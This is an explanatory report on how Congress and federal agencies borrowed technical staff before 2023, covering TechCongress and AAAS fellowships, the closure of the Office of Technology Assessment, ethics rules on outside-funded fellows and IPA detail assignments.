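# Placing technologists in the US government before 2023: the Horizon fellowship, TechCongress and detailee programs

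## Why Congress and federal agencies borrowed technical staff

The United States Congress employs few people trained as engineers or computer scientists, and federal agencies have long had trouble hiring them in fast-moving fields. Both have filled part of the gap with borrowed staff. Scientific societies and nonprofits pay specialists to work in a government office for a year or two, universities and agencies lend out their own employees, and some agencies hire technologists for a fixed term. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress this way since 1973. TechCongress, a nonprofit, began placing technologists there in 2016. A third program concentrates on artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy started it in 2021, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service later took it over. When AI became a priority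 in Washington in 2023, people from all three programs were working on it in congressional offices, and a dispute followed over who was paying them.

### Who does the work on a bill, a hearing or an oversight letter

Members of Congress rely on personal office staff, who serve one member, and committee staff, who answer to the chair or to the senior member of the minority party. House rules limit a personal office to 18 full-time and four part-time employees. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023), a report from Congress's in-house research agency, the Congressional Research Service, found an average of about 15 people per office in 2023, of whom only about eight worked in Washington. The rest worked in the member's district, where much of the work is helping constituents deal with government agencies.

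The Washington office includes a chief of staff, a scheduler and press staff, which leaves a handful of people to cover all policy issues. The usual policy aide is a legislative assistant, who handles one to nine issues, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and constituent mail, and meets with advocacy groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) bases this description on 144 job advertisements, which typically asked for no more than two years' experience on Capitol Hill.

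Committee staff can specialize more than personal office staff. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose subjects include health care, energy and telecommunications, had 88 staff in 2023 by Petersen's count. Saksa noted in *Roll Call* that people generally consider committee staff Congress's subject-matter experts. But some personal aides also do committee work. According to the U.S. Senate's *About Committee & Office Staff*, junior senators protested in the 1960s and 1970s that chairs controlled most committee staff, and in 1975 the Senate gave every senator money for personal aides who do this work but report to the senator. A technologist in a personal office can therefore spend much of the week on committee business.

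A bill often starts with one of those legislative assistants. The aide studies the problem, talks to agencies, companies and advocates, and writes a memo for the member. Attorneys in the chamber's legislative counsel office turn the idea into legal text. After the member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee, and most bills go no further. If the chair takes up a bill, committee staff review the text, negotiate changes and prepare the markup, the meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it.

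Committees do most of the work on hearings. The checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) begins with a staff memo to the chair on why the hearing is needed, what it should cover, who might testify and what political message it should carry. Staff then select and invite witnesses, brief the members and assemble briefing books, which contain suggested questions, a chronology, relevant statutes and court decisions, and comparisons of pending bills. An aide who does not understand the technology will struggle at several of these steps, above all in choosing witnesses and writing questions that a well-prepared executive cannot evade.

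An oversight letter is a written demand for information or an explanation, addressed to an agency or a company. One aide can draft it for one member's signature. *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech, legislative communities* (Gabrielson, 2016) reports that Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, listed letters to agencies, hearing questions and preparation for markups as ordinary tasks. JC Cannon, a former Microsoft privacy specialist and one of the first two fellows, described preparing the questions, research and biographies for a technology hearing. This is staff work done by someone who knows the subject, and very little of it resembles engineering.

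### How Congress lost its technical advisers

For more than two decades, Congress had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972, after members had complained for years that the executive branch both proposed technical programs and supplied the experts who testified for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, with the office's director as a non-voting thirteenth member. Committee chairs could request a study, the board could order one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which set out options without recommending any. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143, and contractors did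 much of the remaining work. The office cost $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment called it slow and sometimes biased, and said it duplicated work that other agencies could do. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress set out to shrink government, and the office was an easy target. The House voted to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate amendment to save the office failed by 54 votes to 45, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a July report by COSSA, a social-science association. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close the office, and it shut on September 29, 1995. Houghton's *In Memoriam* (1995), a farewell in the *Congressional Record*, thanked more than 200 people who had worked there.

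Congress never repealed the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, partly filled the gap, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it opened a dedicated science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

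This closure explains only part of the shortage, though advocates of fellowships, including Moore, often start their history with it. People often complained that the office's long studies arrived too late for the decision at hand. An aide with a vote in a few days needed a knowledgeable colleague to call, and the cuts to committee staff in the same year probably did more to reduce that kind of help. House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995, a drop of 35 percent. The number never recovered, and Petersen found 1,170 in 2023. These figures are approximate because they come from telephone directories, but the 1995 drop is too large to be a counting error.

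Only the House had a lasting loss of committee staff. Senate committees fell from 1,094 staff to 915 in 1995, then grew to 1,194 by 2022, according to *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023).

Budgets tightened again after 2010. One member testified to House appropriators that total funding for House salaries and expenses fell by 10 percent between fiscal years 2010 and 2019, or 15.9 percent after inflation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019).

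House members also chose to spend a smaller share of their office budgets on policy staff. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) classified 236,000 quarterly payroll records by each employee's duties. The median office spent 27.1 percent of its allowance on staff with policy duties in the 1995–96 Congress and 18.3 percent in the 2013–14 Congress. The decline occurred in offices of both parties and continued when control of the House changed hands, which counts against the idea that conservatives were cutting funds for an institution they distrusted. Crosson and colleagues attribute the decline to two developments. Party leaders took over the writing of major bills, which made a member's own policy staff less useful, and majorities became so insecure that members preferred to spend on constituent service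 and communications.

The policy aides who remained were mostly young and did not stay long. Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019 for *Congressional Brain Drain*. Average tenure was 3.1 years, 43 percent planned to leave by the end of the Congress then in session, and most of those in charge of a policy area had only one or two years' experience on the Hill. Salaries fell after the 2007–2008 Congress, and resources for legislative staff had begun to shrink well before that. In *Staff Departures Hit Two-Decade High as Congress Seeks Fixes*, Wilkins reported from payroll data that House staff left in 2021 at the highest rate since at least 2001.

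Low pay may explain less of the staff turnover than reformers tend to assume. *Polarization and the Ties That Bind* (Brant, 2024) used interviews and a survey of staff who served in 2017 and 2018, and found that polarization, by lowering job satisfaction, did more than low pay to make people want to leave. House offices received a budget increase for 2022, the largest in more than a decade according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). If Brant is right, better salaries alone would not have kept experts in place, though they might have helped attract people who could earn several times as much at a technology company.

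### A cybersecurity vote in 2013

Moore experienced the shortage himself in 2013, when he was on the staff of Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. The House was about to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill to let companies and the government exchange information about cyber threats, and Waxman needed a recommendation. Moore (2021) later told a House committee, in *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, that he was stuck on what counts as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for the Department of Homeland Security or a private company to anonymize data. The privacy case for or against the bill depended heavily on the answers.

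He found nobody on the congressional staff who could explain, so he went to a technology company's lobbyist. He told Bordelon that having to ask a big technology company had made him "deeply uncomfortable" (*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, 2023).

An aide in that position can call other people. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center found that congressional staff see the Congressional Research Service as a quick compiler of research and see executive-branch staff as the people with deep technical knowledge. But the executive branch also had a stake in this bill, since the question was partly what the Department of Homeland Security would do with the data.

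Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, estimated in 2021 that fewer than twenty of Congress's roughly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. This was his best guess, not a count, and his organization exists to supply such staff. But even if the true number were several times higher, most offices would still have no one with that background.

The general decline in staff affected every subject, so it cannot fully explain a gap of that kind. Moore said health care was still decently represented in Congress, and he attributed the difference to recruitment. People usually reached the Hill through campaigns, unpaid internships or family connections (his father, a former Senate aide, had helped him get his start), then worked their way up from jobs that paid about $28,000 a year. A mid-career software engineer had no obvious place to apply.

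### Four ways in

A permanent employee is on the office's own payroll with no end date, although members of Congress can dismiss their staff at will. Low budgets and narrow recruitment had mostly kept technologists out of these jobs.

A fellow works full time for a fixed term, usually one or two years, in a congressional office, committee, agency or think tank, known as the host office. The host office's staff direct the fellow's work, but an outside body usually pays the salary. In a TechCongress (2026) job posting, for example, the fellow reports to a senior aide such as the legislative director and does much the same work as other congressional staff. The Congressional Research Service memo that Moore attached to his testimony describes fellowships as generally meant for people with advanced degrees or substantial professional experience, so fellows are not interns. Not having to pay the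 fellow is a large part of the appeal for the host office.

A detailee is an employee lent to another organization for a set time who stays on the original employer's payroll, such as an agency engineer who spends a year with a Senate committee. Agencies can also borrow people from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

A term-limited government hire is a federal employee whose appointment ends after a fixed period. The government calls some of these employees fellows. For example, the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Congress authorized in its defense act for fiscal year 2020, offers one-year posts in the Defense Department or in congressional offices. The law treats its fellows as federal employees, on a federal salary.

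Nobody outside Congress could easily tell how many people had come in by each route. Moore complained in 2021 that there was no public list of congressional fellowship programs, and asked for a register showing where each fellow worked and who paid them.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months AI, previously a specialist subject, was one on which every senator needed a position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. That autumn the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums at which senators questioned executives, researchers and advocates. Offices looked for staff who understood the technology, and Bordelon reported that new fellowships appeared across Washington to supply them. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told Bordelon that congressional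 offices were still "woefully underfunded and understaffed", particularly on technology, and that outside fellowships had become essential for bringing in mid-career experts.

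## AAAS and TechCongress fellowships in Congress, 1973 to 2022

In 1973 seven scientists and engineers began working in congressional offices with no salary from Congress. In its *Program History*, AAAS counts them as the first class of its fellowship, but it did not run the effort alone. The American Physical Society chose its first fellow at the same time, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers already had someone working in Congress. By 1977–78 twelve societies were sponsoring 18 fellows, with AAAS coordinating, according to Scribner and Shoaf's *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows* (1977).

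Scribner, who worked for AAAS, and Shoaf, who worked for the physical society, were candid about motives. Organizers called one purpose "arrogant" because it assumed that Congress lacked expertise and scientists would supply it. They also had a "humble" purpose, which was to teach scientists how policy comes about, a subject they knew little about. This second purpose later became legally important because ethics rules in both chambers accept fellows paid by outside sources only if the program mainly educates them.

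### How a scientific society places a fellow

Each society selects and pays its own fellows. At IEEE-USA, the American policy arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, six volunteers, at least three of them former fellows, read the applications. They fly three to five finalists per fellowship to Washington for interviews, according to IEEE-USA's *General Information*. In early September, fellows from all the societies attend a two-week AAAS orientation on the legislative process, the federal budget and current science policy, and AAAS tells them which offices want a fellow.

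After that, the fellows look for a job by visiting offices and interviewing, then choose among their offers. IEEE-USA reports that openings have always outnumbered fellows.

Fellows receive a stipend. The American Physical Society's *Congressional Science Fellowship* page lists $88,992 for the year, plus allowances for relocation, travel and medical insurance premiums, and the American Institute of Physics pays $91,000. IEEE-USA varies its stipend with experience and provides no insurance, so its fellowship is easier to accept for someone whose employer continues their benefits.

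Only a small share of the AAAS program's fellows work in Congress. AAAS and its partners had 284 fellows in 2021–22, according to ASU News' *7 ASU graduate alumni earn placements in prestigious science policy program* (2021), and 300 in the following class, which AAAS's *STPF ushers in 50th anniversary with its largest fellowship class* (2022) called the largest yet. AAAS itself sponsors more than 150 posts in the executive branch but only two in Congress, so the number of science fellows there depends on how many posts about 30 partner societies decide to fund.

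The societies did not specifically seek computer specialists. IEEE-USA does not recruit for specific technical backgrounds because it believes members of Congress want breadth. According to the 2019 Congressional Research Service memo that Moore attached to his testimony, AAAS required at least a doctorate, which would have excluded many experienced software engineers. AAAS's cohort of six AI specialists did not arrive until autumn 2023.

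Early fellows doubted that anyone could measure their influence. William Moomaw, who had a key role in congressional action on ozone and fluorocarbons, told Scribner and Shoaf that so many people shape a bill before it becomes law that fellows often cannot recognize their original contribution. Arthur Silverstein, a fellow in 1976–77, thought some of a fellow's most important work was preventing things such as an ill-timed hearing or a bad amendment, which leaves almost nothing for an outsider to count.

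Scribner and Shoaf had hoped the program would persuade Congress to hire scientists and perhaps to start its own fellowship. By 1977 congressional offices were hiring some scientists, and the Office of Technology Assessment had taken six fellows, more than any other host. A fellowship funded by Congress still seemed unlikely, partly because of worries about how the public would see it.

### Moore's version for technologists

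Travis Moore wanted to place technologists in Congress, as the societies had placed scientists. In mid-2015 he sought $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. In *Help Me Launch TechCongress!*, Moore (2015) explained that $2,400 would pay for a six-week startup course in San Francisco, and most of the rest for a conference trip and a desk in a shared office. He had already put in $12,000 of his savings. The campaign raised $8,080 from 119 backers. Moore planned to have two fellows in Congress in January 2016 and 50 by 2020.

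LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then gave a larger sum, which TechCongress called a philanthropic seed investment. New America, a Washington think tank, housed the project in its Open Technology Institute. The first call for applications, preserved in the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2015), offered nine months in a congressional office. More than 200 technologists applied in three weeks, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows*, and TechCongress accepted two. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, also lists the Ford Foundation's NetGain Partnership among the initial funders and reports that TechCongress separated from New America in 2021.

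TechCongress now takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, caps each funder at 25 percent of its budget, and gives funders no influence over the choice of fellows, their training or their host offices. These rules come from its *About Us*, which dates from several years after 2022, so they may not have applied to the early budgets. Hoffman probably supplied well over a quarter of the budget when he was the only funder the program could name. The ban on corporate money would not have excluded him, because he gave as an individual.

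TechCongress recruited from a narrower range of subjects than AAAS but accepted a wider range of qualifications. In its first years it looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering and did not require a doctorate, as Khan recalls in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Journalists, economists and geneticists came later. Early fellows included the first chief technologist of the American Civil Liberties Union, the founder of a ride-sharing startup and a naval intelligence officer specializing in offensive cyber operations, according to *Travis Moore*, a speaker biography from the security conference BSidesLV.

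Many technologists applied to TechCongress, even though a fellowship could mean a six-figure pay cut. Moore told the House in April 2021 that 865 had applied over the previous year. TechCongress placed 16 people in its two classes of 2021, so it accepted roughly one in fifty if most of the 865 were competing for those places. Nearly a quarter of all fellows to that date were military veterans.

TechCongress matched fellows with offices much as AAAS did. Fellows trained together and then settled on an office, and TechCongress staff at first stayed out of that decision. Some fellows wanted blunter advice about which offices to avoid. TechCongress later split the program into a 12-month fellowship for mid-career technologists and a 10-month one for early-career technologists. For several years, it called the early-career group scholars.

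### Seventy-five placements by the end of 2022

TechCongress publishes a page listing its fellows and their host offices by cohort. Most of the older entries appear twice, so the table omits the duplicates. It stops before the January 2023 class. Where the page marks a committee post only as "majority" or "minority", the table lists the party that held that position at the time.

| Cohort | Placements | Democratic offices | Republican offices | Party not stated |
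|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2021 fellows | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021–22 scholars | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| June 2022 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **75** | **38** | **26** | **11** |

The 75 placements involve 74 people because Leisel Bogan was placed twice, with Senator Mark Warner in 2019 and with a digital service team in 2020. Ellie Sakhaee, a 2021 fellow, is listed without a host office.

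TechCongress fell far short of Moore's target of 50 fellows by 2020. It made 16 placements that year and 39 in total over its first five years. Four of the 16 were on a one-time team that helped Congress work remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

TechCongress says it serves both parties equally and has made equal numbers of placements with each in recent years. Among placements with a known party, Democratic offices led 38 to 26 over the whole period. Most of that gap arose by 2020, when Democrats had taken 22 of 35 such placements. From 2021 to 2022 the split was 16 to 13, which is close to even given that seven other entries name no party.

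Senators and Senate committees took 43 of the 75, although the House has more than four times as many members. Forty-two fellows worked in the offices of individual members, including party leaders, and 27 worked for committees. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which handles federal cybersecurity, took six, more than any other host.

### The 2018 evaluation

In 2018, with its third class in place, TechCongress had an outside evaluator study how fellows worked. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows: both from 2016, three from 2017 and five then serving. He waited until the third month of the current fellows' terms so they would have some experience to describe. He also interviewed seven senior staff who had supervised fellows, four Democrats and three Republicans.

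Shorr asked fellows why their office had wanted a technologist, which legislative tools they had used, how their duties changed over the year and how party politics affected the work. He asked supervisors what made a fellow useful and how TechCongress fellows compared with others they had managed.

Letters were the most common tool, used by seven of the ten fellows. Six had staffed hearings and five had used meetings in the office, but only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Letters are easier to learn, and a bill may take longer than the fellow's term. The fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One thought they shamed recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared should legislate.

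The fellows were particularly well suited to meetings with lobbyists and other visitors because they could tell when a visitor's technical claims were wrong, help that Moore had lacked in 2013.

Fellows also became useful quickly. One noticed within a month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. After two months, another covered a departing colleague's duties until the office found a replacement.

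Seven of the ten hosting decisions were related to the member's committee assignments. But when asked which subjects had attracted the office, most people declined to name one, and three fellows said that "tech touches everything."

Fellows did not always attribute their success to technical knowledge. One of the fellows with the most policy experience credited success on the Hill to being "an activist more than a technologist". Another worried about speaking too confidently on technologies outside his own field. A supervisor who had also hosted AAAS fellows thought the AAAS fellows had more trouble getting beyond their research specialty, but this was one person's comparison.

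Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress while Shorr was conducting his interviews, and many members questioned him poorly. A fellow who prepared a member for those hearings blamed the lack of technical staff. That explanation is plausible, but the fellow had an obvious interest in it. Other things also limit what a member can do in a few minutes of questioning.

Shorr reached ten of the 13 people placed by then. He did not set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses, as a typical evaluation would, and he covered TechCongress's own operations in a separate confidential report. He interviewed no offices that had gone without a fellow. His findings are good evidence of what fellows did day to day but weak evidence that Congress made better decisions because of them.

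### Privacy and security first, AI second

Few of the subjects fellows worked on before 2023 would have counted as AI policy at the time. Shorr lists encryption, biometric privacy, rules for autonomous vehicles and drones, health information technology and government hacking. RSA Conference's *Travis Moore*, another speaker biography, lists Russian hacking, encryption, facial recognition privacy and autonomous vehicles. The 2019 Congressional Research Service memo mentions surveillance, patents, cybersecurity, data security and network neutrality, but not AI. Facial recognition and driverless cars depend on machine learning, so some fellows dealt with AI, but mostly as a privacy or transport question.

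Antitrust became a specialty of TechCongress fellows around 2020. Anna Lenhart worked that year for the Democrats on the House antitrust subcommittee, and TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to draft the subcommittee's report on technology monopolies. Marissa Gerchick and Divya Goel later served on the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. TechCongress also says its fellows contributed to the investigation of a Facebook whistleblower's allegations and to a law against imports made with forced labor in Xinjiang. The only AI item among its headline achievements is helping to organize the 2023 hearing with Sam Altman.

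The best candidate for earlier AI work is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems used in decisions such as who gets a loan. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced versions in 2019 and again in February 2022. B Cavello was a fellow with Wyden in 2021, and the January 2022 class included Maia Hamin with Wyden and Ro Encarnacion with Clarke. At least one of them probably worked on the bill, but TechCongress's list gives only the fellows' offices, not their duties, so it doesn't show whether any of them helped draft or negotiate it.

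Fellows also took on pandemic-related work. In a statement published by New America, TechCongress's founder said that 22 technologists went to Congress after COVID-19 struck. He credited them with writing technology provisions in relief bills and revealing that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was not accurately tracking deaths in minority communities.

### Why an outside body may pay someone in Congress

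Reporters who looked into fellows' pay in 2023 cited the wrong law for Congress. Bordelon wrote in *Politico* that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits nonprofits to pay such fellows, and *Fortune* (2023) repeated that the act covers people working on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies.

The act's definitions do not support this. The U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees* defines the "Federal agency" that can take part in an assignment. The definition covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and several named bodies in the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. House and Senate offices are not on the list. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's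 personal staff bears little resemblance to the Library of Congress. The act matters for fellows in executive agencies, while the authority for fellows in Congress comes from each chamber's ethics rules.

Both chambers prohibit private support for congressional offices by default. In March 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", private money that supplements a member's official budget. Two months later a House ethics panel extended the ban to donated labor, since a free employee is worth as much as the money needed to hire one. The panel exempted internships and fellowships that mainly benefit the participant's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. AAAS fellows had been working in Congress for four years by then.

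The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still applies this exception. A member may choose the fellow but may not raise money for a program that places fellows in the member's own office. The office may not assign duties that benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, the House Science Committee may accept a scientist whom a pharmaceutical company pays to work there for a year, provided she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company.

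The House defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education program who continues to receive their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. This definition fits TechCongress awkwardly, because many technologists leave a job and live on what the program pays. The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* (2022) uses a broader description that includes pay from professional associations and other organizations. The narrow House wording does not seem to be an obstacle in practice, since the House manual approves an example in which an educational program gives a visiting fellow a stipend and health insurance.

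Detailees come under a separate exception for help from government bodies. The House manual notes that federal law lets executive agencies lend staff to committees but has no similar provision for members' personal offices. A nonprofit's fellow can therefore work in a member's personal office, which an agency detailee normally cannot do.

In the Senate, Rule 38 contains the ban, and the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* explains the exception. The supervising senator must decide that the program's main purpose is to educate the fellow, not to get the office's work done. A fellow whose money comes primarily from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. TechCongress's 25 percent cap helps here because it prevents any funder from being the primary one. But elsewhere in the guidance, the committee states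 the restriction more broadly, for any outside entity that funds a program. It does not explain when a charitable foundation with views on technology policy has an "interest" in a bill, which became the central question in 2023.

Rule 41 of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* also requires an office to report a fellow's funder and pay at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. Full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House had no comparable pay report, and the House Ethics Committee notes that fellows the House does not pay are not its employees. The public register that Moore proposed in 2021 would also have shown the amount of each fellow's funding and any organization the money passed through. He wanted to bar fellows from lobbying their old office for a year after leaving.

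Senate offices often failed to file proper paperwork on their fellows. In *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined all 2,014 forms on fellows available in April 2016. About 27 percent omitted the source of the fellow's pay and about 24 percent omitted the amount. Of the IEEE-USA alumni who had served in Senate offices, 76 percent had no paperwork on file, though the alumni list goes back to 1974. Other fellows named AAAS as their funder when a partner society was paying them.

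The educational test is also hard to reconcile with what offices say they want. Moore presented TechCongress to the House as a remedy for missing expertise, and supervisors praised fellows to Shorr for making the office faster. The fellow who filled a departed colleague's job was presumably learning a lot, but was also doing the work of a regular employee. Both chambers leave the host office to monitor the distinction between learning and regular staff work, though the office has good reason to want the extra help.

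### A government-paid copy at the Defense Department

Congress could avoid the problem of privately paid fellows by having the government pay them, as it does on a small scale with the Technology and National Security Fellowship. Moore testified that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen, who wrote the legislation for it, modeled it on TechCongress. Cotton's office hosted a TechCongress fellow, Aaron Barruga, in 2019, the year Congress authorized the national security fellowship.

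The law sets pay at about grade 10 of the federal pay scale. Graduates with an associate's or bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics are eligible, but those who go to Congress also need at least three years of relevant work experience. Moore expected the first full class to be in Congress in autumn 2021.

The Defense Department's version is narrower than TechCongress. It sends people only to offices that work on defense and national security, and its stated aim is to increase the number of technical specialists the department employs. It also replaces one conflict of interest with another, since a fellow paid by the department may be helping a member of Congress oversee it.

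## Technologists on temporary terms in agencies and the White House before 2023

Congress meant the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 mainly to strengthen state and local governments by letting them exchange staff with federal agencies. From 1975, however, agencies used it mostly to bring in university employees, according to testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989). A companion report, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989), counted 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies over five fiscal years, or about 800 a year. These postings, known as IPA assignments, also let a nonprofit pay for a technologist in an agency. Horizon later used them for its agency fellows.

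### How an IPA assignment works

The agency and the outside employer must both agree to an assignment. Under the U.S. Code, the work must be "of mutual concern" to them, and the agency head must decide that it will benefit both. State, local and tribal governments, universities and federally funded research centers can take part. Some nonprofits can too, but a federal agency must first certify them, using their bylaws, proof of nonprofit status and evidence that their work relates to public management. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance to agencies from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), one agency's certification is permanent and any other agency may accept it.

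The assignee must have worked for the outside employer for at least 90 days in a career position. Students in temporary research or teaching jobs do not qualify. The agency, the employer and the assignee sign an agreement that sets out the duties, goals, division of costs and applicable conflict-of-interest laws. It should also guarantee that the assignee can return to the old job or a comparable one. OPM tells agencies not to use assignments to get around limits on staff numbers or to help people change careers.

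An agency can either give the assignee a temporary federal appointment, with federal pay, or take the person on detail from the home employer. Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, wrote in the memo *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that, as he understood it, agencies virtually always chose details.

The first term can last up to two years, full-time or part-time, and the agency head can extend it by up to two more. Either organization can end it early, and it ends automatically if the assignee leaves the home employer. A detailee can lead a project and assign work to federal staff but, under current OPM guidance, cannot rate or discipline them. Agencies used to differ in how they interpreted this. NASA let assignees in supervisory posts review their subordinates' performance, while the General Services Administration did not let assignees supervise anyone.

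### What a nonprofit pays for an agency post

The law lets the agency reimburse the home employer for all, part or none of a detailee's pay and benefits. OPM advises that the organization that gains more should pay the larger share, but the two sides negotiate the split.

Suppose a nonprofit pays a machine learning specialist $150,000 a year, spends another $45,000 on benefits, and lends her to an agency for a year to work on a specific project. Leaving travel aside, the cost is $195,000, and the two organizations could divide it in any of these ways:

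| Arrangement | Nonprofit pays | Agency pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reimbursement | $195,000 | $0 |
| Nonprofit covers 15 percent | $29,250 | $165,750 |
| Full reimbursement | $0 | $195,000 |

If the agency instead put the specialist in an established federal position with a minimum salary of $160,000, it would have to add $10,000 to her pay, even if it reimbursed nothing. Otherwise, a $390,000 donation to the nonprofit could cover her pay and benefits for a two-year term.

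The 15 percent in the second row is the Department of Energy's target for the home employer's share. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined nine people assigned to the department and found that their home employers had met the target for seven of them, saving the department about $33,000 per person. NASA set a 10 percent target in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with could not pay.

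Agencies can legally take on assignees without reimbursing their salary or benefits, but the four agencies that GAO studied most often reimbursed all or most of both. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a research team at the General Services Administration, has used all three arrangements and says that an academic on sabbatical, for example, may need no reimbursement.

### Which ethics rules apply

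A detailee counts as a federal employee under most ethics laws, even when the government pays nothing. One of them, section 209 of the criminal code, normally bars anyone except the government from paying an executive branch employee for government work. It has an exception for money from state and local treasuries, which covers state universities but not nonprofits. Cusick reported informal advice from the Justice Department that section 209 does not stop other home employers from paying a detailee, because the 1970 act specifically allows them to. This argument is strong, since the U.S. Code explicitly allows details "with or without reimbursement".

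Section 208 bars a detailee from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect the finances of the detailee or the home employer. For example, a university employee who supervises a federal research project cannot recommend their own university for the follow-up work unless the agency grants a waiver. Some agencies use waivers to let detailees manage grants that involve their home institution, if the grants are unrelated to their own work there. Others refuse because they assume the detailee's first loyalty is to that institution.

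These rules are harder to apply to the home employer's donors. Cusick's list of parties whose interests count includes an assignee's employer and anyone with whom the assignee is negotiating for a job, but not a donor to the employer. If an investor in AI companies gives money to a nonprofit that pays a detailee, the detailee must avoid matters that affect the nonprofit's finances, but the rules do not clearly require the detailee to avoid matters that affect the investor's companies.

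Detailees also cannot represent their home employer before federal agencies during the assignment, and afterwards they can never represent anyone else on a specific contract, grant or case in which they took a substantial part. The disclosure requirements are weaker. Someone who fills a designated senior position for more than 60 days in a year must file a public financial report. A detailee whose duties were created for one project generally does not have to file one, although the agency may require a confidential report.

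### Why nobody knows how many there are

The Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration each told GAO that they had taken in fewer than 100 new people a year on IPA assignments in fiscal years 2016 to 2020. That was less than 1 percent of each agency's civilian workforce. Officials said many offices did not know the option existed.

The auditors compared the agencies' figures with OPM's personnel database. The Energy Department reported 53 people arriving between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but the database showed one. All four agencies used only details, which, unlike appointments, they did not have to report to OPM. OPM had cited the database's low numbers as a reason for not reviewing how agencies ran their assignments.

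The Defense Department could not tell GAO whether some of its components had any assignees, and in 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency could not accurately count its own. In 2017 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which funds research, found that the foundation's conflict-of-interest controls for assignees needed improvement.

GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures on detailees. OPM refused, arguing that new reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program. GAO replied that most of the agencies it asked had supplied complete data promptly. In its *Appendix*, a status report on audit recommendations for fiscal year 2026, OPM still disagreed and planned no action.

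There is no government-wide count of how many assignees worked on AI before 2023. One of the 11 agreements GAO reviewed at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, was for a manager of AI programs. Officials credited that work with major advances in voice recognition. The job was to manage research rather than advise on how the government should regulate AI.

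### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, has long relied on borrowed staff. In March 2016, 19 of its 117 employees were fellows, according to Vice. In 2022, the source of some fellows' pay caused a scandal.

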